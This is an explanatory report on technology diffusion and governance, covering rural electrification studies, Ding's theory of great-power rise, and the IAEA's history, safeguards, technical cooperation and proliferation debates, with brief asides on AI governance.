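Rural counties that got electricity early kept growing faster for decades after the rest of the country had it too. If electricity caused that difference, rather than some other advantage those counties had, a study that ends after five years misses much of the benefit.

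### Electricity in Kenyan villages

A randomised trial avoids the problem of favoured places, because chance decides who gets the connection. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020) reports one such trial in rural Kenya. The researchers offered households a connection to the national grid at randomly set prices and compared households that received different offers.

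Demand dropped sharply as the price rose. The households that did connect used very little electricity, and the economists found no meaningful medium-run effect on their economic or other outcomes. The cost per household fell when more neighbours connected together, since they shared the same line. Even then, Lee and colleagues estimated that the connections were worth far less to households than they cost to provide, whatever price the households paid.

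If, for example, a connection costs $1,000 to build and a family values it at $200, giving it away loses $800 of value, unless the connection also benefits other people or the family has undervalued it. Both are possible. A poor family may want electricity but be unable to borrow the money for it, and frequent power cuts or slow paperwork make a connection less attractive. Waste and theft during construction also raise the cost. The weak result in Kenya may therefore be partly due to how the utility and the banks worked, and better rules for them might have improved it.

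To benefit from an electricity connection, a family must be able to pay for the power, own something that runs on it and have a use for the result. An American dairy farmer with a nearby market could buy a milking machine and sell more milk. A family that can afford only a few light bulbs benefits from better light, but its income won't rise much. The US government seems to have understood that a connection wasn't enough, because in 1934 it set up a separate agency that lent households money for electrical appliances.

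The American and Kenyan results are less contradictory than they look. In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram think that studies of electrification disagree because they use different methods, examine different programmes and populations, and differ in whether gains can spill over to neighbours. A study of whole counties captures the jobs a new mill gives to people from unconnected homes, which a comparison between households may miss. Lee and colleagues also found that the effects in Kenya varied even between people in neighbouring villages, so a single average can hide families who gained a good deal.

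The most common objection to the Kenyan trial is that it did not run long enough. Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, accepts that the early gains are often small, but argues from the American record that later gains can transform an economy. Evidence from Rwanda gives some reason for caution. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, in *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, returned to 41 communities that had joined the grid up to ten years earlier. Nearly half of the households still had no connection, and even directly under the lines barely more than 80% had one. Connected households used little electricity, and their use had not grown.

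The Rwandan study covered ten years, still a short period compared with the American evidence, and it tracked electricity use without comparing incomes with those in similar villages off the grid. But if households are not using more electricity after a decade, it seems unlikely that electricity is steadily making them richer. In the working-paper version, Masselus (2024) and her co-authors concluded that economic development alone could hardly justify the expense. A government could still decide that everyone should have electricity as a matter of fairness, as many did with clean water.

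### Machine tools and engineering schools

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the rise of great powers with a similar distinction between having a technology and using it. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more than the country that invents it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the "leading sectors" explanation, in which many scholars attribute a country's rise to out-inventing its rivals in a few new industries, overemphasizes invention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version of that explanation, in which a great power gains dominance through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

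Ding's main example is the United States overtaking Britain in the late nineteenth century. He points to machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts for other machines. With accurate tools, a factory could make parts so alike that any one would fit any finished product, and workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. American manufacturers used this method for guns, then for sewing machines, bicycles and much else. On the leading-sectors view, chemicals were among the industries that should have determined which country pulled ahead, but Germany was the country that excelled in them.

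None of this was secret, and European engineers could buy the same tools. Ding thinks the United States benefited more from them because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried the methods from one industry to another. The Morrill Act, a federal law of 1862, helped by granting states land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts". In his account, a country needs this broad base of competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant research laboratories.

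Ding's second case is Japan in the 1980s. Japan did not go on to overtake the United States, even though its firms dominated consumer electronics and the leading-sectors view implied that it would. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely and quickly through the American economy.

His argument explains both cases well, but the evidence is much weaker than for the genes or the Medicines Patent Pool. There have been very few changes in the leading economic power, and the countries involved differed in almost every way. The United States had a huge domestic market, plentiful raw materials and expensive labour, all of which gave factories a reason to buy machines even without new colleges. The colleges may also have grown because industry already needed engineers. There is no comparison group, such as a set of failed negotiations, to show what would have happened without the Morrill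 Act.

Drezner's view is also harder to dismiss than these cases suggest, because invention and diffusion usually occur together. A country with a strong computer industry has many people who can teach others to use computers. Ding is explaining the power of nations, so his theory does not address who gains within them. The lag in British wages showed that this is a separate question.

### Which rules made a difference?

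Rules that removed a specific obstacle had the clearest effect on how fast a technology spread. Open release of the gene sequences saved other researchers from having to negotiate, and the REA's loans covered a building cost that farmers could not pay all at once. The Medicines Patent Pool also removed an obstacle, but in many small markets a generic firm with a free licence still had to win approval from the local regulator and find enough buyers. Engineering schools may have done more than any of these to spread technology, but that is the least certain of the four cases.

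Patent law had the strongest effect on the division of gains. When Indian firms could copy HIV drugs, most of the value of each treatment went to patients and whoever paid for their care, rather than to the patent holder. Celera's fees shifted money from drug companies to Celera and left less research to profit from. The REA made no rule about who should gain, but its loans supported the price of land, so landowners probably did better than their tenants.

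The weakest results came from rules that extended access to people who could not yet do much with it. The best example is the household connections in Kenya, and another is the pool's licences for countries where no firm planned to sell. Both look successful if one counts only connections or licences. Managers of an AI programme who counted user accounts could make the same mistake, and would find out only by checking whether people earned more, learned more or lived longer.

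## How was the IAEA designed, and how does it work?

Governments designed the IAEA in the mid-1950s, after failing to agree on a much stronger body that would have owned the world's uranium and its most dangerous nuclear plants. The IAEA leaves both under national control, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. The diplomat Dean Acheson and the public-power administrator David Lilienthal led a committee to prepare the American position, which consulted experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* identifies the experts' most radical conclusion as the claim that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if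 national governments kept running nuclear plants themselves. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's founding treaty and worked at the agency for more than 20 years.

Much of the work needed to build a nuclear bomb is also needed to produce nuclear power. An inspector at a national enrichment plant can measure the uranium but can't tell how the government intends to use it later. If only an international authority may run such plants, a government reveals its intent by building its own.

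The experts therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, whose powers *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes. The authority would have owned the mines, refineries and enrichment plants. States could have run ordinary power stations on fuel treated to make it useless for bombs, which the experts wrongly believed was possible. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no government would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

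President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June 1946, and Baruch made it harsher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with his own plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan | IAEA Statute (1956) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, but private firms mine and refine | National governments | National governments |
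| Existing American bombs | Handed over in stages | Handed over in later stages | Destroyed within three months | Not covered |
| Response to a violation | Openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Penalties under each state's own law, with the veto kept | Loss of assistance and a report to the Security Council |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of these talks "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that American ignorance of these was the Soviet Union's only leverage. Once the survey was complete, the United States could have abandoned the plan and kept both the findings and its bombs. Gromyko's timetable had the opposite flaw,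 because it required the Americans to disarm before they could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb.

A better timetable might not have helped. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin's government regarded foreign access as a threat in itself. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to build a bomb soon. Two of the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

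The UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But no plan could work without Soviet consent. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have changed the result. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

### Atoms for Peace and the uranium bank

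President Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to a bank run by a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The bank would help other countries develop nuclear energy and gradually reduce the stocks available for weapons. It would also avoid the worldwide inspections that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

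The Soviet Union had little reason to take part in the bank. Fischer puts the arsenals in 1952 at about 1,200 American warheads and 50 Soviet ones. If each side had given up enough material for 40 warheads, the United States would have kept 97% of its arsenal and the Soviet Union 20%. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and offered to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. By 1960 the American arsenal had grown to 18,700 warheads and the Soviet arsenal to 1,700. The bank also had few potential customers, since nuclear power did not become practical until the 1960s. The IAEA opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan in 2019, but to insure against interrupted supplies rather than to advance disarmament.

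The Soviet Union joined the negotiations anyway. In an abstract on CISAC's *Institutions and Organizations*, the historian David Holloway explains that the Soviets wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear work. They also backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts, inspections and reports. Many of these countries suspected that the great powers wanted inspections so they could keep the technology to themselves.

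Representatives of 81 countries approved the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, in October 1956. To take effect, it needed ratification by 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. It came into force on 29 July 1957. Under Article II, the agency must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

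Inspectors had a right of access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the material they were checking, but only for projects that the agency assisted or where governments had asked for safeguards. Because the bank was almost empty, there was little to inspect. *Inspectors for Peace* (Davenport, 2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, reports that the IAEA hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

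Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, criticizes both designs. Baruch's controls were too tight for rivals who feared each other to accept. Eisenhower's advisers worried mainly about a diversion large enough for hundreds of bombs, so they paid too little attention to a country that wanted only a few.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

That smaller danger became harder to ignore after France tested a bomb in 1960 and China tested one in 1964. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to cooperate. They negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

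The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another develop it. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

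The NPT gave the agency far more to inspect than the Statute had. A country that joined the treaty had to open its nuclear accounts to inspection even if it had built everything itself, without IAEA help. This did more than anything else to turn the agency from a would-be supplier of uranium into an inspectorate. It is harder to tell whether the treaty also slowed the spread of weapons, because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to refuse to join.

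A committee of member states began working out the detailed rules in 1970, and according to Davenport, commercial worries narrowed them. Some European governments feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and had earlier asked to inspect themselves. Countries that exported uranium won an exemption for raw material. The United States wanted inspectors to be able to check a government's declaration against outside information, including intelligence. The committee broadly agreed that inspectors should verify declarations, but it never defined verification, and it required states to hand over only the minimum information needed.

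India's test of a nuclear device in 1974 revealed another gap, because India had not joined the treaty. The main exporters of nuclear technology then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which works outside the IAEA to coordinate limits on sensitive sales.

### Who decides and who pays

The 35-member Board of Governors holds most of the power. Each year the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the leading country in that region also gets a seat. All the member states, meeting as the General Conference, elect the other 22 members for two-year terms, after which they have to step down. Countries chosen for their technology can stay on indefinitely. Politics can also affect selection, as when South Africa lost its place in 1977 because of apartheid.

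No country has a veto on the Board. A simple majority decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority. The Board appoints the Director General, who heads the staff, and the General Conference must approve the appointment. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. It can send the budget back or suspend a member, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations.

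The Statute splits the agency's costs into two groups. All members share the cost of staff, meetings and inspections through compulsory dues on a scale modelled on the UN's, so the richest countries pay most. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote. Charges to users and voluntary contributions, which donors can cut at any time, fund equipment and materials for individual countries. Inspection therefore has more secure funding than practical help, which is why many members joined. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has long lobbied the agency to give more weight to technical cooperation, its programme of equipment, training and advice.

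Scholars disagree about whether the IAEA's two mandates conflict. The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a summary of Roehrlich's book, describes the agency's mission as paradoxical because spreading nuclear knowledge could help to create new nuclear weapon states. In a roundtable on the book by RJISSF, a forum for security scholars, one contributor disagreed and saw the combination as an obvious step towards governing the technology worldwide. The combination, which Davenport calls a carrot-and-stick approach, makes political sense because countries without nuclear weapons would have had little reason to pay for inspections of themselves if they got nothing else. The technical risk remains, because an engineer who learns to handle plutonium for a power programme can use the same skills in a weapons programme.

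### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards under the NPT start with a declaration, in which a government lists its nuclear material, says where it is and describes the plants that use it. The government then keeps these accounts up to date, and inspectors visit to check them against what is there. The inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved something.

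Inspectors account for nuclear material much as a shop accounts for its stock. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 104 kg, the missing 1 kg is "material unaccounted for". Someone may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a small error at a small plant is tolerable. But a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be out by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, without any theft. This is why inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

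Most discrepancies have innocent explanations, and the staff try to settle them with the government concerned. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for the Board's decision, so Board members can delay a case while they negotiate.

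The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can stop assisting a state, ask for equipment and materials back, and suspend the state's membership rights. None of these would stop a government that has its own uranium and engineers. Only the Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. The negotiators of the 1970s expected the risk of exposure and referral to the Council to deter most governments from cheating. For that to work, inspectors had to find the cheating and other states had to act on it.

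### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA's failure in Iraq was mainly one of detection. Iraq had joined the NPT and let inspectors into the sites it declared. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the IAEA released confidential information to support its conclusion that Iraq was keeping its commitments. But after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex they had visited regularly. Under the rules, inspectors had focused on the material Iraq declared, and they had little means of looking for anything else.

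The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. A state that accepts it must also tell the agency about places that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make parts for enrichment machines, as well as its uranium mines and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs, since a few particles of dust can reveal that someone has enriched uranium in a building. They can therefore look for a hidden programme as well as check the declared one. However, the protocol is voluntary, and a government with a hidden programme has the strongest reason to refuse it.

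Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was going well, and gave it more authority only after something had gone wrong. They strengthened its safety work after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, much as they strengthened safeguards after Iraq.

Once Iraq's nuclear programme was known, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give it up, and IAEA inspectors spent much of the 1990s dismantling it with powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides. Iraq had just lost a war, so its case is weak evidence of what the Council would do to an undefeated country. In early 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Its inspectors knew Iraq well by then, but the United States and its allies did not rely on that knowledge and invaded anyway.

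### North Korea's open defiance

North Korea gave the IAEA its first full declaration in 1992, and inspectors' samples soon suggested that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to examine two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing the waste, but North Korea refused. In April 1993 the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. Fischer, writing in 1997, had thought the threat was contained. The deal delayed the programme, but after it collapsed, every major government knew what was happening and failed to stop it.

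The case also bears on Wallace's argument about the veto. He had called Baruch's attack on it meaningless because, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war. That was a fair point about the Soviet Union, which no vote could have restrained. It applies less well to a weaker state with a protector on the Security Council, because the protector can veto sanctions that might have changed the weaker state's mind.

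### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran's record includes failures of both kinds. An exiled opposition group, not IAEA inspectors, revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The later response was stronger than the response to North Korea. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted closer inspection and an enrichment limit of 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that weapons normally require. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium well past the limit.

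IAEA inspectors closely tracked Iran's enriched uranium. Their last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA considers 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium roughly enough for a bomb, so Iran could make about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. This matches Director General Rafael Grossi's public warning.

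On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. The 12-day war destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to inspectors, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also left inspectors unable to track Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Later that year they returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. By mid-September inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). Their one reported visit in that time was to the Bushehr power station on 12–15 September.

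Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month for the first time in 20 years. The United States had helped draft the resolution, so one of the countries accusing Iran of blocking inspections had also bombed the sites in question. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told its members that it could not rule out diversion of declared material. It did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant in June 2025, but inspectors cancelled their first visit because the strikes began on the day it was planned.

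Iran says it still accepts its obligations but cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran also asked the agency to protect its confidential information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme. These reasons are convenient for a government that may have something to hide, and the agency does not accept that they justify the lack of access. But they also reflect a weakness in the design, because an inspector's report on where a country keeps its uranium could help an enemy choose targets, much as Soviet leaders feared in 1946. Inspectors should normally check uranium this highly enriched every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to verify Iran's stock for 17 months.

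## Did the IAEA spread the benefits of nuclear technology?

The IAEA's founders wanted it to spread the benefits of nuclear technology as well as carry out inspections. In his 1953 speech, Eisenhower said that a special purpose of the new agency would be to provide abundant electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Most of those areas still have no nuclear power. The agency has done better with cheaper uses of radiation in medicine and farming, though its budget for this work is small.

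### What the technical cooperation programme pays for

For 2024, the IAEA set a target of €96 million for the voluntary fund that pays for most of its technical cooperation. Of its 177 members, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. In 2023, by the IAEA's count, only 82 of 175 members paid in full.

The IAEA had total revenue of €724.1 million in 2024, including €423.3 million in compulsory dues. The fund's target of €96 million was about 13% of total revenue. The agency spends more than this on technical cooperation, because donors also give money and equipment for particular projects, and compulsory dues pay for the staff who run the programme. But the sums are still modest. The programme serves roughly 150 countries and territories, so dividing €96 million equally would give each about €640,000 a year. That could train some specialists and equip a laboratory,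 but a large power reactor costs several billion euros.

Health and farming usually receive the largest shares. Doctors use radiation to treat cancer, and plant breeders use it to mutate seeds, then select the plants that yield more or resist drought. Water engineers measure natural isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) to estimate how old groundwater is. If a town's well draws on water that fell as rain thousands of years ago, the well may run dry. The agency also helps governments plan their energy supply and set up regulators for nuclear power.

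According to DevelopmentAid, nearly half of cancer patients need radiotherapy, and many of them still cannot get it. The IAEA's Rays of Hope initiative supplies equipment and had built a network of 11 specialist "anchor centres" by 2024. Radiotherapy machines need trained physicists, spare parts and steady electricity to work, so the number of centres does not show how many patients lived longer.

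A project starts with a request from a government. For the 2028–2029 programme, the IAEA asked governments to submit short project outlines by 31 May 2026 and advised them to use their previous allocation as a guide when costing new projects. This advice keeps plans realistic, but a country that received little last time may ask for little again. Politics also seems to matter. Countries whose policies differ from those of the United States have tended to receive more help while they sat on the Board of Governors or after they made concessions on non-proliferation.

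### Clearing the tsetse fly from Zanzibar

The agency's best-known success was on Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, in Tanzania. Tsetse flies there spread nagana, a wasting disease that kills cattle and makes the survivors less productive. From 1988, before the main IAEA campaign, workers treated cattle with insecticide and hung insecticide-soaked screens in the forests. This greatly reduced the number of flies but did not eliminate them.

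In 1994 the IAEA and the governments of Tanzania and Zanzibar began to release sterile male tsetse flies. Technicians bred the flies in a laboratory at Tanga, on the mainland, and sterilized the males with gamma radiation, which left them still able to mate. Light aircraft dropped them over Zanzibar twice a week. A female tsetse usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male will probably never have young.

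The insecticide had to come first because a fixed number of sterile males can shrink a small wild population but not a large one. Suppose the wild population would normally double each generation, and 9,000 sterile males compete with 1,000 wild ones. Only a tenth of matings are fertile, so the next generation has 200 wild males instead of 2,000. After another release of 9,000, only about one mating in 46 is fertile, and the following generation has about nine wild males. If the campaign had started with 10,000 wild males, the first release would have left more than half of matings fertile, and the wild population would have grown by about 5%.

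Over three years the project released more than eight million sterile males. Biologists examined trapped females and found that many more were failing to produce young, which is good evidence that the sterile males caused the population decline that followed. The team caught the last wild fly in September 1996. Farmers could then keep more productive breeds of cattle, and milk output rose, although better breeds and veterinary care probably account for some of the gain.

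The agency supplied the radiation technique, training and much of the coordination. The two governments provided staff and sites, foreign donors paid part of the cost, and the earlier insecticide campaign had made the task manageable. Zanzibar would probably not have used sterile flies at that time without the agency, because few other organisations had the expertise. But the island was an unusually favourable place, since new flies could not easily cross the sea. On the African mainland, flies can return to cleared land from neighbouring areas.

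### Why nuclear power fell short of the hopes

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Some 70 years later, about 30 countries had nuclear power stations, which supplied about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s. Reactors produce at least as much electricity now as they did then, but other sources have grown much faster. South Africa has the only nuclear power station operating in Africa, the continent with the most people who lack electricity.

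Cost explains much of this. A nuclear plant is cheap to fuel but very expensive to build, and its owner must borrow for years before selling any power. Large reactors also need large grids. Engineers generally avoid letting one generating unit supply more than about 10% of a grid's power, because its sudden shutdown could black out the country. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of about 10,000 megawatts, which is more than most African countries have.

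Lenders made the problem worse. The World Bank lent money for an Italian nuclear station in 1959 but financed no others, and it did not lift its ban on nuclear lending until 2025. The Bank's refusal to lend probably mattered more to a poor country that wanted a reactor than anything the IAEA could offer from its technical cooperation fund.

Accidents turned many voters against nuclear power. Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to speed up its withdrawal after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Austrian voters had already refused in 1978 to let a finished reactor start. The Philippines also completed a plant that never operated.

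National policy explains why countries with similar incomes made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power because its government backed a large, standardised building programme in the 1970s. Italy gets none from reactors of its own. Both countries belong to the IAEA and could use the same advice, so access to the agency's help cannot explain the difference.

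The IAEA may have mattered more to countries new to nuclear power. The United Arab Emirates followed its guidance on laws, regulators and training before opening its first reactor in 2020. But the country was rich enough to pay a South Korean consortium to build the plant, and it might have bought similar advice from consultants. The agency may make a nuclear programme safer and faster once a government has the money and political support for one, but there is little sign that it can provide either.

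### Did peaceful help spread nuclear weapons?

A more serious criticism is that the help was dangerous. India is the clearest example. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The criticism also matters for AI. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI policy can learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology.

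India's reactor came from a deal between governments, and most research on the question concerns such deals. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. In his analysis, even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk. He supported the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

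Fuhrmann thinks the overlap between civilian and military skills is only part of the reason. Peaceful help also creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a community of scientists, which may make leaders more willing to try to build a bomb.

The main difficulty is that suppliers did not choose their partners at random. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same agreements to study why governments offer nuclear help, and found little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that suppliers favoured allies and countries with which they shared an enemy. A country with a powerful enemy may also want a bomb whether or not it receives nuclear help. Fuhrmann even found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Some of the link may therefore exist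 because the wish for a bomb led to the agreement. Statistical controls for threats and wealth can reduce this problem, but they can't account for secret government plans.

Agreements are also a rough measure of help, because a treaty that led to a few student exchanges and one that led to a working reactor both count as agreements.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries were more likely to seek weapons if they had received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers mining uranium, making it into fuel and dealing with the fuel after use. The finding does not extend to help with cancer clinics or fly control. It also has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's, because a government that is secretly considering a bomb has a good reason to request fuel-cycle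 projects. The study is therefore stronger evidence that fuel-cycle help is a warning sign than that it causes countries to seek weapons.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four scholars responded to Fuhrmann's article. One of them was Matthew Kroenig, whose own research had linked proliferation more narrowly to the sharing of bomb designs and the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. If he is right, banning a few sensitive exports would remove much of the danger without restricting most peaceful projects.

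Hymans (2011) went further and argued that civil cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. He based this on the history of Yugoslavia, which received outside help and never built a bomb. This could happen if, for example, a physicist goes abroad on a fellowship and does not come back. One country cannot show how common the effect is, but it shows that more help does not always increase military capacity.

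### What changes when researchers count reactors

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) looked at whether a country had a power reactor, rather than at agreements or research reactors. This avoids counting plans that were never carried out, such as those of the more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build. Miller calculated how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. In the table, a country-year is one country observed for one year, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

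| | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. When Miller also counted countries with reactors under construction, the risk was two and a half times as high as in other countries. Over 20 years, that would be a chance of about 10% instead of 4%. However, richer and more industrial countries are both more likely to build reactors and better able to build bombs.

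To allow for this, Miller ran nine statistical models with different measures of nuclear power and different controls. In seven, nuclear power was associated with a lower risk of starting a weapons programme, but none of the nine estimates could be reliably distinguished from zero. In the least favourable model for his argument among those that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with nuclear power had 40% higher odds of starting a programme. Having an industrial base raised the odds about sevenfold.

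Miller deliberately did not control for cooperation agreements. If a power programme spreads weapons by leading a country to sign such agreements, controlling for them would hide part of the effect. Leaving them out made his test more favourable to the theory he was criticising.

These results still depend on very few events. Only one of the 15 starts took place in a country with a working power reactor, Argentina, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, so they make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a modest one. His evidence on success is even weaker. Of the countries that sought a bomb from 1954 onwards, four of the nine with a nuclear power programme got one (44%), compared with three of the eight without (38%). If North Korea is counted as having a power programme, the rates become 50% and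 29%.

Miller's explanation is that nuclear power makes a weapons programme technically easier but politically harder. A power programme attracts inspectors and spies, so a government that wants a bomb may prefer to build secretly, as Israel and North Korea did. In 1983 the CIA thought an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign-supplied reactor, so it paid too little attention to other routes. A country with nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

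Much of this restraint came from deliberate policy. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and plutonium technology to five countries, including South Korea and Pakistan. From 1978 it would supply nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Miller calls the old fear of nuclear power partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because people who shared it took steps that made it less likely to come true. His findings do not show that sharing would have been safe without those controls.

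Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right. Broad nuclear help may have given some governments the skills and confidence to consider a bomb, while a visible power programme that relied on imported fuel made it harder to build one. The case against the IAEA is weaker than the case against governments that sold sensitive technology, because most of the agency's projects have no military use. But its fuel-cycle projects deserve closer checks before approval.

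### The complaint about the bargain

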